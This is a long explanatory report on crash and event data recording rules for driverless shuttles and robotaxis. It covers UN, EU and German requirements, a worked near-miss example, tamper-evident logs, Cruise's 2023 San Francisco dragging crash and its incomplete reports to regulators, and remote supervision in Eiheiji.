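The oldest device in this group is the event data recorder, which UN Regulation No. 160 covers for cars and vans and No. 169 for heavier vehicles. The text of No. 160 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines it as a device that records a vehicle's motion just before or during a crash, without sound or video. One of its triggers is a change in forward speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. As with the windscreen recorder in Las Vegas, hard braking alone would not reach this threshold. If a three-tonne shuttle hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 13 km/h, the shuttle slows by roughly a third of a kilometre per hour. A recorder built around this trigger could miss the collision unless something else, such as an airbag, set it off.

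In March 2026, UN negotiators chose ten readings per second over two for these devices in the next version of the rules, despite industry objections about the burden, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For a shuttle at 18 km/h, that means a reading every half metre instead of every 2.5 metres. The negotiators put off rules on event data recorders for driverless vehicles because these might overlap with the automated driving recorder. Under a Dutch proposal, a new group is to take up that task and look into more sensitive triggers and data that survive a fire. Its first meeting was set for 30 November.

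UN Regulation No. 157 introduced a recorder for automated lane keeping systems. As Lexploria sets out, these systems drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, and the original rule capped their speed at 60 km/h. The recorder logs when the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, with the date and time of each event. This is enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A shuttle with no driver on board raises other questions, such as what a supervisor in the control room told it to do.

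EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, goes further. The text on EUR-Lex lists 17 events that the driving system must record while it is active. These include requests to the remote supervisor and the supervisor's replies, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, collisions, failures, and arrival at a minimal risk condition. Each entry must include the date, the position, the time to the second, accurate to within one second, and, where appropriate, the reason. The software version must be identifiable for every event. The vehicle needs to store some lane-change and lane-crossing events only if they happen within 30 seconds before a more serious event.

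The EU text recommends space for 2,500 time stamps, to match six months of use, but sets no minimum. That allows about 14 entries a day, which might suit a private car. If a shuttle asks for permission to pass an obstacle 20 times a day, the requests and replies alone make 40 entries. With another five for starts, stops and faults, the memory would fill in about eight weeks. The oldest entries would then be deleted first, subject to any retention period in other laws, so a passenger who took three months to find a lawyer could find that the record of the trip was gone.

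The data must survive a crash and remain readable when the main power supply has failed. In cars and vans, it must survive crashes as severe as the standard UN crash tests. For larger vehicles, including most shuttles, the maker can instead test the storage device with a mechanical shock and mount it in a protected place. Anyone with lawful access can read the data through at least the standard diagnostic port, and the maker must supply instructions. A rule like this would have made the shuttle's log easier to recover after the Whitby crash, when the manufacturer had closed.

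In March 2026 the European Commission amended this regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. The amendment did not change the recording duties. Other driverless vehicles, including shuttles, remain in a small-series scheme that caps each type at 1,500 registrations a year in the EU.

German law adds a duty for the vehicle's keeper, who for a shuttle is usually the transport operator. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data:

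- the vehicle identification number
- position
- when and how often someone used, activated and deactivated the autonomous function
- when and how often someone approved alternative manoeuvres
- system monitoring data, including the software version
- surroundings and weather
- network conditions, such as latency and bandwidth
- which safety systems were switched on or off, their condition, and what triggered them
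- forward and sideways acceleration
- speed
- the state of the lights
- the power supply
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside

The keeper must store the data when the remote supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, after an unplanned lane change or swerve, and during other disruptions to the service. Lawmakers seem to have had remote supervision in mind, since a log of network latency would be little use in a car with a driver.

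| Rule | When the vehicle records | What it keeps | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 160 | A crash or another strong physical trigger | Motion data from just before and during the event | No |
| UN No. 157 | Listed events during automated lane keeping | Event, reason, date and time | No |
| EU 2022/1426 | 17 listed events while the software is active | Event, reason, date, time, position and software version | No |
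| German section 1g | Interventions, accidents, near-accidents, swerves and other disruptions | 13 kinds of data, including speed, acceleration and latency | Not listed |
| UN No. 185 | Listed events, plus triggers such as collisions | Timed events; motion and sensor data around a trigger | Yes, 7 seconds before and after |

### An emergency stop with no collision

In an invented incident in a German town, a shuttle with eight passengers waits behind a parked van and sends the control room a request to pass. The supervisor approves it. The shuttle pulls out and has reached 18 km/h when a pedestrian steps from behind the van, 7 metres ahead. The software takes half a second to respond, during which the shuttle covers 2.5 metres. It then brakes at about 3.6 metres per second squared and stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian. Nobody outside is hurt, but a standing passenger falls and breaks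 a wrist.

The recorder that the EU rule requires might record a request sent at 08:14:20, the supervisor's reply at 08:14:31, the start of a lane crossing at 08:14:36, the start of emergency braking at 08:14:38 and the end of braking at 08:14:40. The log includes the crossing because it came less than 30 seconds before the emergency. These five entries would not answer all the questions the passenger's lawyer would have.

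| Question | EU 2022/1426 | German section 1g |
|---|---|---|
| Was the software driving? | Yes, answered | Yes, answered |
| Did the supervisor agree before the shuttle pulled out? | Yes, with times | Yes, from the commands sent |
| Was the connection slow at that moment? | No answer | Yes, from the latency |
| How fast was the shuttle, and how hard did it brake? | No answer | Yes, answered |
| Which software version was running? | Yes, answered | Yes, answered |
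| When did the software first detect the pedestrian? | No answer | Not clearly |
| Was the passenger holding on? | No answer | No answer |

The missing speed and braking data could decide the case. When a vehicle carries standing passengers, the EU rule limits acceleration and braking in ordinary driving to 2.4 metres per second squared, though an emergency may justify more. The shuttle exceeded that limit. Whether it had to depends on how far away the pedestrian was when the software could first have reacted, and the EU event list does not include that distance. The EU rule also requires cameras in the passenger compartment if the safety concept includes a remote supervisor, so that the supervisor can see inside, but it does not require the vehicle to keep the images.

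Each recorded time may also be wrong by up to a second in either direction, so the two seconds between pulling out and braking could have been anything from zero to four. Both times probably came from the same clock, in which case the errors would largely cancel out. That would not help when comparing the shuttle's log with one from the control room, which has its own clock.

Data recorded under No. 185 would also show that the software was driving. But the images and time-series data depend on a triggering event such as a collision, and this shuttle touched nobody. Unless something else in the incident counted as a trigger, there might be no pictures of the pedestrian. The German rule would work better here because it expressly covers near-accidents, though someone must still define a near-accident in advance, in terms a computer can apply.

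### The dispute over time to collision

One candidate is time to collision, the time left before impact if both parties keep moving as they are. To calculate it, the software divides the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. When the pedestrian appeared, the gap was 7 metres and the shuttle was closing it at 5 metres per second:

7 m ÷ 5 m/s = 1.4 s

By the time the brakes acted, the gap had shrunk to 4.5 metres and the time to collision to 0.9 seconds. The time to collision reached its minimum, about 0.75 seconds, when the shuttle was 2 metres from the pedestrian and had slowed to just under 10 km/h. It then rose because the shuttle's speed was falling proportionally faster than the gap. A recorder would have recorded the incident with a threshold of one second, but not with a threshold of half a second.

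The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that near misses should trigger recording. The two industry associations most affected, CLEPA and the carmakers' body OICA, submitted a position paper and amendments of their own. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the documents. Near misses are useful to regulators because they are much more common than crashes and can expose the same faults. A shuttle that keeps detecting pedestrians too late will probably have many close calls before it injures anyone, and a recorder triggered only by collisions would preserve none of them.

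The Commission returned to the subject in October 2026 with evidence from a large American study of everyday driving. The study used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. Time to collision scored 0.832, meaning that it rates a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 83 times in 100, where chance would give 50. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored slightly higher, at 0.883. These results support measuring near misses in general, but they make a weaker case for choosing time to collision as the trigger. The data also came from human drivers, and a slow shuttle that stops for every obstacle may produce a different pattern.

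The industry's main worry is the volume of data. After the vote in June, CLEPA warned that "excessive or non-essential data retention" would raise storage costs, complicate vehicle design and create bottlenecks in meeting the rules. The warning was about recorder data as a whole.

For a time-to-collision trigger, the strength of the complaint depends on the threshold. If the shuttle brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stops 1 metre behind a queue of cars, its time to collision falls to 1.4 seconds. With a two-second threshold, the recorder would save this ordinary stop, along with perhaps a hundred like it every day. If four cameras each take ten pictures a second and each picture needs 200 kilobytes, one 14-second clip needs about 112 megabytes, and a hundred clips about 11 gigabytes. That much data fits on the vehicle but is expensive to send over a mobile network and tedious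 to review. With a one-second threshold, the gentle stop triggers nothing and the recorder still catches the emergency. The burden therefore looks manageable for a slow shuttle, provided that regulators choose the threshold with some care, but a threshold that suits shuttles may not suit a lorry on a motorway.

The software can calculate a time to collision only for an object it has detected. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the trigger will not save a recording of even a very close near miss, whatever the threshold. False detections cause unnecessary recordings, as when a shuttle mistakes steam from a manhole for an obstacle and saves a clip each time. Adding other triggers, such as an emergency button or a call to the control room, would catch some of the cases that time to collision misses.

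The EU already uses time to collision for another purpose, which gives some idea of suitable values. EUR-Lex sets out when an automated vehicle must avoid a collision with somebody who moves into its lane. The minimum time is the closing speed divided by twice the maximum braking rate, plus the delay before braking starts and half the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a shuttle with standing passengers at 18 km/h, when another vehicle cuts in, this comes to:

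5 ÷ (2 × 2.4) + 0.1 + 0.06 ≈ 1.2 s

If another vehicle cuts in with more time to spare than a formula specifies, the shuttle must avoid hitting it, provided the other vehicle was visible beforehand. At 20 km/h, the specified time is 1.32 seconds for shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers and 0.71 seconds for others, which may brake harder. A recorder could use a similar formula, so that its threshold changes with speed and the kind of shuttle.

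The negotiators did not settle the recording of near misses in time for the vote, and by March 2026 they were treating it as work for a second phase. The meeting notes, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, record a request for clearer concepts and a clearer account of what near-miss recording would add to safety. The group on automated driving has asked for a mandate to amend both sets of rules. It expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, a manufacturer can record near misses voluntarily, and in Germany the keeper must store data on them.

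### Making alterations detectable

A log can settle a dispute only if both sides believe that nobody has changed it. The EU rule asks for "adequate protection against manipulation" of stored data and mentions an anti-tampering design as an example, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. A tamper-evident log is one way to meet it, and works in four steps:

1. The recorder adds a time stamp to each new entry.
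2. It calculates a hash, the short code that links each entry to the previous one.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key, ideally one held in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that recorder.
4. It sends the latest signed hash to a computer that somebody else controls, such as a transport authority.

Three entries from the invented incident show how the chain works. To keep the sums easy, each entry is a four-digit number, the seconds followed by the event's number in the EU list. In that list, 04 is a supervisor's reply, 05 is the start of an emergency manoeuvre and 06 is its end. Each entry's code is the last three digits of the total when the entry is added to 7 times the previous code. The first entry has no previous code, so its calculation starts from zero.

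| Entry | As a number | Original code | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:31, supervisor replies | 3104 | 104 | 104 |
| 08:14:38, emergency braking begins | 3805 | 533 | 333 |
| 08:14:40, emergency braking ends | 4006 | 737 | 337 |

In the last column, an intruder has changed the start of braking from 38 to 36 seconds, so that the shuttle appears to have reacted sooner. The second entry now reads 3605 and produces the code 333, but the log still holds 533. If the intruder replaces that code too, the third entry no longer matches. Recalculating all the codes gives a final code of 337, but the transport authority has 737 on file. An intruder with the secret key could also sign the false chain, but the copy held elsewhere would still reveal the change.

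This toy code would be useless in a real vehicle. Changing the recorded time of braking to 48 seconds makes the second entry 4805 but leaves its code at 533, so nobody would notice the change. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

The outside copy also protects against deletion. If somebody removes the last two entries, the remaining one is still consistent with itself, and only the authority's later hash shows that something followed it. If the recorder sends a hash once an hour, an intruder with full control of it can rewrite anything logged since the last hash. It would be better to send one immediately after every emergency stop or supervisor's command, which takes very little data. When there is no mobile signal, the unsent part of the log remains exposed until the connection returns.

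The EU rule allows the recorder to overwrite its oldest entries when the memory is full. Nobody can then recalculate the chain from its beginning, so the recorder must keep the hash of the last deleted entry as a new starting point.

These steps cannot prove that any entry is true. If the recorder's clock was ten seconds slow or the software misclassified a pedestrian as steam, the chain preserves the error. If somebody fed the recorder false data before it calculated the hash, those data still receive a valid signature. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the log with an independent source, such as a passenger's phone video, a street camera or the control room's records.

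### Privacy and access to the data

A log of times and positions can identify passengers if someone combines it with other information. On a small service that runs between a few homes and a clinic, a record of the 08:14 trip might be enough to work out who was on board and where they were going. Images are more sensitive, because they also show passers-by who never chose to use the shuttle. Limiting them to 14 seconds around a trigger protects people far better than continuous video would. A time-to-collision trigger with a high threshold would lose much of that protection, because it would save clips of people during ordinary stops. This loss of privacy seems a stronger reason for caution than the cost of storage.

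The EU rule reduces the risk by removing details from one set of data. When somebody retrieves crash data from a vehicle's event data recorder, the accompanying entries from the driving system must not contain the date, the time or anything else that could identify the vehicle, its owner or its user. For timing, they give only the interval between each entry and the crash trigger. That is enough for researchers comparing many crashes, but not for the lawyer in the invented incident, who needs real times to match the shuttle's log to the control room's. Investigators therefore need access to the full log, including the date and time.

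Other laws govern access to that log. The EU rule makes the data available under the conditions in EU or national law, so the rule itself gives an injured passenger no right to see them. European data protection law lets people ask for personal data about themselves, but a shuttle's braking rate is not clearly personal data about a passenger who fell. German law requires the keeper to give the section 1g data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, a public body, on request. The UN's guidance document treats privacy similarly. A vehicle that also has manual driving controls must display when the automated function was on or off, but data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

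Access to the record is a sensitive issue because the record can determine who pays. If it shows that the automated system was in control, legal responsibility in Great Britain would lie with the company authorised for the vehicle's self-driving, not the person on board, as TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains. That company may also store the data, since the UN rules allow storage away from the vehicle. A tamper-evident log would make it hard for the company to alter the record unnoticed, but would not oblige it to show the whole record to anyone who asks or to point out the relevant part.

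## Cruise in 2023, a crash that was recorded but not fully reported

This case involves a robotaxi rather than a shuttle, but its data trail is unusually well documented. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The car's cameras and sensors recorded the whole sequence, and by the next morning more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

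Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash using data that Cruise supplied. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and large parts of Exponent's published analysis are blacked out. Koopman (2024), an independent safety engineer, merged the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light.

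### Two impacts, three seconds apart

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

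The robotaxi's software had been tracking her for more than half a minute. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before contact, in response to an unidentified object, and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h).

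Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also said that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, since the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Koopman adds that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

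### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again.

The software chose its response to a collision based on where it estimated the impact had occurred on the car. It made this estimate from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. At that point, the lidars supplying these positions could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

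A frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop. For this side impact, the software selected a pullover in the outermost lane, to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) with the pedestrian underneath.

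As the car dragged the pedestrian, her body resisted its movement and a wheel slipped. The software detected that the wheels were no longer turning together, treated this as a loss of driving ability, and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

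Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A log of faults alone would therefore have shown little until the wheel slipped. To explain the movement, an investigator needed the software's classification of the impact, the position it had assigned to the pedestrian and the map it was using. The images that the new United Nations rules require would have shown most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the final stop.

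Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. A stationary car blocks traffic, which San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for, but a blocked lane is clearly the smaller risk after an impact with an unidentified object. The same applies to a shuttle with no attendant to look underneath.

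### The first nine hours

The notes on the Quinn Emanuel report by Luu give a detailed timeline of the data.

| Time | What became available | Did it show the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.29 p.m. | A 3-second video with sound, which the car sent to the remote assistance centre | At most the beginning |
| 9.32 p.m. | A 14-second video from nine cameras, also sent by the car | No |
| From 10.17 p.m. | A contractor's photos and videos of the scene, more than 100 in all | Yes, as a trail of blood along the car's path |
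| 2.14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras, copied from the car | Yes |
| 3.45 a.m. | A message in the company's incident chat channel | Yes, in words |
| 6.28 a.m. | A link to the 45-second video in the same channel | Yes |

The full video was ready at 2.14 a.m., but nobody noticed for more than four hours because Cruise's system alerted staff only after processing all the other data from the car. The police could have impounded the car, which held the most complete record of the crash. Instead, they let Cruise take it back to its own premises in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, which ended before the dragging.

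Some of the remote assistance staff may have known from the start what had happened. Cruise interviewed them on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Yet the centre had described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise did not upgrade it to a major one until 11.31 p.m. Quinn Emanuel later tried to interview these two people, but one declined and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening. The car had logged its movements to hundredths of a second, but the best evidence of what its supervisors saw was notes made more than a week later. A shuttle operator could avoid this gap by recording the control room's screens and conversations.

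At 3.45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths, probably with the pedestrian underneath. He posted this in the chat channel, which then had 77 employees in it. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. where the dragging was discussed. At 6.45 a.m. the senior leaders discussed it too, and decided not to change the company's press statement.

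They were preoccupied with a different error, which was that early news reports had blamed the robotaxi for the whole collision and had not mentioned the Nissan. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended around when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Its staff also told them, well into the afternoon, that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

### What the authorities saw and heard

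Cruise briefed officials throughout 3 October. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | In the meeting, with interruptions |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The video froze repeatedly, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Upload at 1.40 p.m. the same day |
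| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), with the highway patrol | The two sides disagree about which video they watched; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Upload on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise phoned and did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether it offered the video | Copy on 19 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | In the meeting |

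Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA asked by email whether the software or the remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. While preparing for the meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". According to at least two participants, Wood paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise told NHTSA what happened after the impact.

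The DMV said the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise participants said the department was shown the full version, though several recalled connection problems. A forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely shown the full video, but considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise had plainly never told the department about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency.

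The written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting required a report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days, each describing the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, drafted the one-day report. The deputy general counsel and the communications director were supposed to approve it. They did not mention the dragging when they discussed the draft, and its account ended with the collision.

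For the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all and reported that nothing had changed. The 30-day report, in early November, was the first to say that the car had pulled her forward. General Motors had pressed for that addition.

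Some Cruise employees believed that the order required them only to notify the agency of a crash. That reading is hard to defend because the order explicitly requires post-crash details. The company also had those details in time, since engineers had presented a detailed analysis of the dragging to its leaders around noon on 3 October, about two hours before the paralegal filed the first report.

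### Penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the danger of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the movement, which had hindered the department's safety oversight. Cruise then paused driverless services in every city and recalled 950 driving systems for a software change that would have kept the car stationary. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 percent.

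NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise over several incomplete crash reports, two of which had omitted the dragging. The consent order set a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also records that Cruise amended four earlier reports to complete their descriptions of what the driving system had done, so the reporting problem went beyond one crash. Cruise offered the utilities commission another $75,000 to settle its complaint.

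Prosecutors also brought a criminal charge against Cruise for providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on pursuing the charge while the company meets certain conditions. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the agreement runs for three years and that Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation.

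Cruise's later admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The law firm had argued that a company trying to hide the dragging was unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA within hours. That is a reasonable point about the briefings, but the charge concerned the written record, and Cruise's admission is stronger evidence than the conclusion of a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors.

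### Having a record and having to disclose it

The car's recording equipment preserved the images, speeds and wheel movements that investigators needed, and none of the published findings suggests that anyone altered the recordings.

Rules can require a company to record data, keep them, supply them on request, and report important facts unprompted. In its briefings, Cruise treated the last of these requirements as optional. One of its officials argued that NHTSA could have asked about the car's movement. A highway patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to explain such things without being asked. The highway patrol official had the better argument, because an authority that does not know a car moved has little reason to ask about the movement.

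Crash footage can inform regulators even when the company's written account is incomplete. NHTSA received the full video about an hour before Cruise filed its incomplete one-day report, and learned of the dragging from the video. The DMV had no copy for another ten days. Regulators could therefore require both a written account and the automatic transfer of crash footage. If Cruise's system had sent the video to NHTSA as soon as it was ready, the agency would have had it about eight hours before its meeting with the company.

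Someone also has to check what the company tells regulators against the recorded data. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging, and the paralegal who wrote the reports did not know either. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. For a shuttle, the rule would also need to specify whether the manufacturer or the transport operator must report, since each may hold only part of the record.

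### Company reports and independent inspectors

American crash reporting still depends heavily on companies' own descriptions of crashes, though NHTSA can ask for video and other data, as it did here. Since June 2025, a revision of the order has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time may make reports more complete, but it also delays the first warning to the regulator.

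British researchers had already proposed a different arrangement. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Arnold and Perren (2022) studied vehicles that, like most shuttles, drive themselves at up to 20 miles per hour with no operator on board. They recommended separate roles for the police, who look for offences, a regulator, which checks compliance with safety requirements, and an independent body, which investigates causes without assigning blame. The independent body would at first investigate every collision involving a vehicle at Level 3 or above, and could interview people and gather evidence at the scene and elsewhere. When the regulator investigated, however, Arnold and Perren expected the manufacturer to do most of the work of finding causes, so the regulator would rely on the company much as NHTSA did.

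The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors of automated vehicle incidents in Great Britain. Their role under the Act is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. This alternative to the American system is still untested. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the police would probably still lead the investigation of a serious shuttle crash in 2026.

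In San Francisco, inspectors with legal powers could have secured the car before it returned to Cruise, and they might have obtained evidence from the two remote workers whom Quinn Emanuel could not interview. But careful investigations are slow, so they cannot replace prompt disclosure by the company. The public report on the minor collision in Las Vegas took more than a year, whereas after the San Francisco crash the DMV needed to know within a day whether other robotaxis might do the same thing. On 3 October Cruise's leaders rejected a suggestion to ground the fleet, which then kept running for three weeks.

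### The case for keeping raw data private

Companies have legitimate reasons to control raw data, such as protecting trade secrets. Cruise redacted Exponent's analysis to protect confidential business information, including much of the section on how the software detects collisions. Such details could help a competitor, and might help someone who wanted to trigger a false response. But a company can publish a redacted version and still give the regulator a complete one. NHTSA's request for the video had "CBI" in its subject line, the usual abbreviation for confidential business information, so Cruise had a way to send the video without making it public.

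Privacy is another reason not to share footage, especially when it shows an injured person. Cruise told the contractor at the scene to bring in the phone with the pictures instead of uploading them to the usual chat channel, and the contractor believed this was to protect the pedestrian. Her privacy was a good reason not to broadcast the video, but Cruise could still have given investigators a confidential copy and stated in writing that the car had dragged her.

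The data can also be hard to interpret, which Arnold and Perren list among the main challenges for investigators, along with commercial sensitivity. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the crash frame by frame and relied on its staff to explain the software. Cruise's vice-president for government affairs said she did not notice the dragging when she watched the video with the mayor's adviser. Someone who sees only part of the evidence may also blame the wrong party, as the early news reports did.

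These difficulties justify sending an explanation with the data, but the regulator should still have as much information as the company. Cruise's engineers could have marked their early findings as provisional and corrected them later. By the time the briefings began, they needed no further analysis to establish that the car had stopped and then moved again with a person underneath.

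## Supervising shuttles from a control room in Eiheiji and Tallinn

In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected to the car only after the impact. Operators that run shuttles without staff on board usually have someone watching remotely throughout the day. Whether this saves any labour depends largely on how many vehicles each person supervises. In Eiheiji, a town in central Japan, one person supervised up to three carts from May 2023. At Tallinn Airport in Estonia, each shuttle has its own remote supervisor.

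### A service on a former railway line

Eiheiji's service was the first in Japan to run at Level 4. It used two kilometres of a former railway line, which the town had turned into a path for pedestrians and cyclists. The economy ministry, METI, set out the conditions in *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). The operator had four seven-seat electric carts, one of them a spare. They followed an electromagnetic wire along the path at no more than 12 km/h. They could not run at night, on frozen ground, or in rain, snow or fog heavy enough to hide pedestrians from the sensors.

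The route was much simpler than a city street, with no crossings and no ordinary motor traffic. According to the police permit, 福井県公安委員会's *対象者許可票* (2023), about 1.5 metres of the path stayed free beside a cart, whether moving or stationary. Slides from the town, 永平寺町's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023), show that staff still rode in the carts on the path's other four kilometres, which have 16 crossings.

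Regulators raised the number of carts per person in stages. A summary from the transport ministry, 国土交通省, lists approvals for one remote driver to run two carts, in February 2020, and three carts, in November 2020. When the three-cart service opened that December, an attendant sat in the back of each cart. The carts moved up to Level 3 in March 2021. By the time Level 4 began, the operator had more than two years' experience with three carts per person. The town warned other places that they might have to go through the same steps.

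### The supervisor's screens and duties

In the 2020 service, each cart had a forward camera and one on each side for remote monitoring, according to 国土交通省's *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要* (2020). With three carts running, one person had nine video feeds to watch. The carts also had a lidar and a stereo camera to detect obstacles, and a bumper switch that stopped the cart on contact.

The move to Level 4 changed the supervisor's legal role more than the equipment. The ministry's announcement, *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (国土交通省, 2023), explains that the approved cart needs no driver on board or elsewhere, because it can stop safely by itself after a fault or a sudden change in the weather. The supervisor is therefore not legally a driver and does not have to watch for every obstacle.

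Japan's Road Traffic Act also requires the supervisor to check that the monitoring equipment is working while the carts are running, and to end the operation at once if it is not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service, report to the police and send a colleague to the scene, who must make it safe.

The supervisor's powers were also limited. In 2024 the carts still could not cross intersections, for technical and legal reasons, and a town official wanted the person managing the operation to be able to decide when they could cross, according to Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024).

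Because someone has to be able to go to the scene, *無人自動運転等の CASE 対応に向けた実証・支援事業* (2023), a project report by the public research institute 産業技術総合研究所, sets the smallest crew at two, a supervisor and a person who can go out to a cart. If both are at the control room, they may swap roles. The institute questioned whether other towns could afford a second person who would rarely have anything to do, and suggested that insurers, security firms or local volunteers might provide one.

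For the same report, insurers and risk consultants scored each risk by multiplying the severity of the harm by its probability. Two of the highest-scoring risks were that the supervisor might be away from the monitors and not notice a crash, and that help might take too long to arrive. The remedies for the first were to bar supervisors from leaving their place while carts were running and to have a stand-in ready. Both concerns are sensible, but they relate to what happens after a crash.

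The town employed local people, including older residents and university students, part-time to run the service. It wanted a system that residents could operate at a cost the area could sustain.

### The parked bicycle

On 29 October 2023, a cart with four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt. The town suspended the service and investigated. According to The Japan Times, the town found that the cart's camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although the separate sensor unit had recognised it.

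One part of the system had therefore detected the obstacle, but the cart still drove into it. When only one of two sensors detects an obstacle, the cart's response depends on how the software combines them. Suppose each sensor misses 2 obstacles in 100, and the misses are unrelated. If the cart stops only when both sensors report an obstacle, it will miss about 4 in 100. If it stops when either one does, it will miss about 4 in 10,000, but it will also stop for every false detection by either sensor, such as the one caused by manhole steam in the earlier pilot. The Japan Times does not say which rule the cart followed.

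The town improved the carts' visual recognition, and the service resumed in March 2024. This was a reasonable correction for bicycles, which are common on a cycle path, but by itself it would not help with other objects the camera failed to recognise. A rule to slow down whenever the two sensors disagreed would cover more cases, and a few needless delays would do little harm on a path where the carts never exceed 12 km/h.

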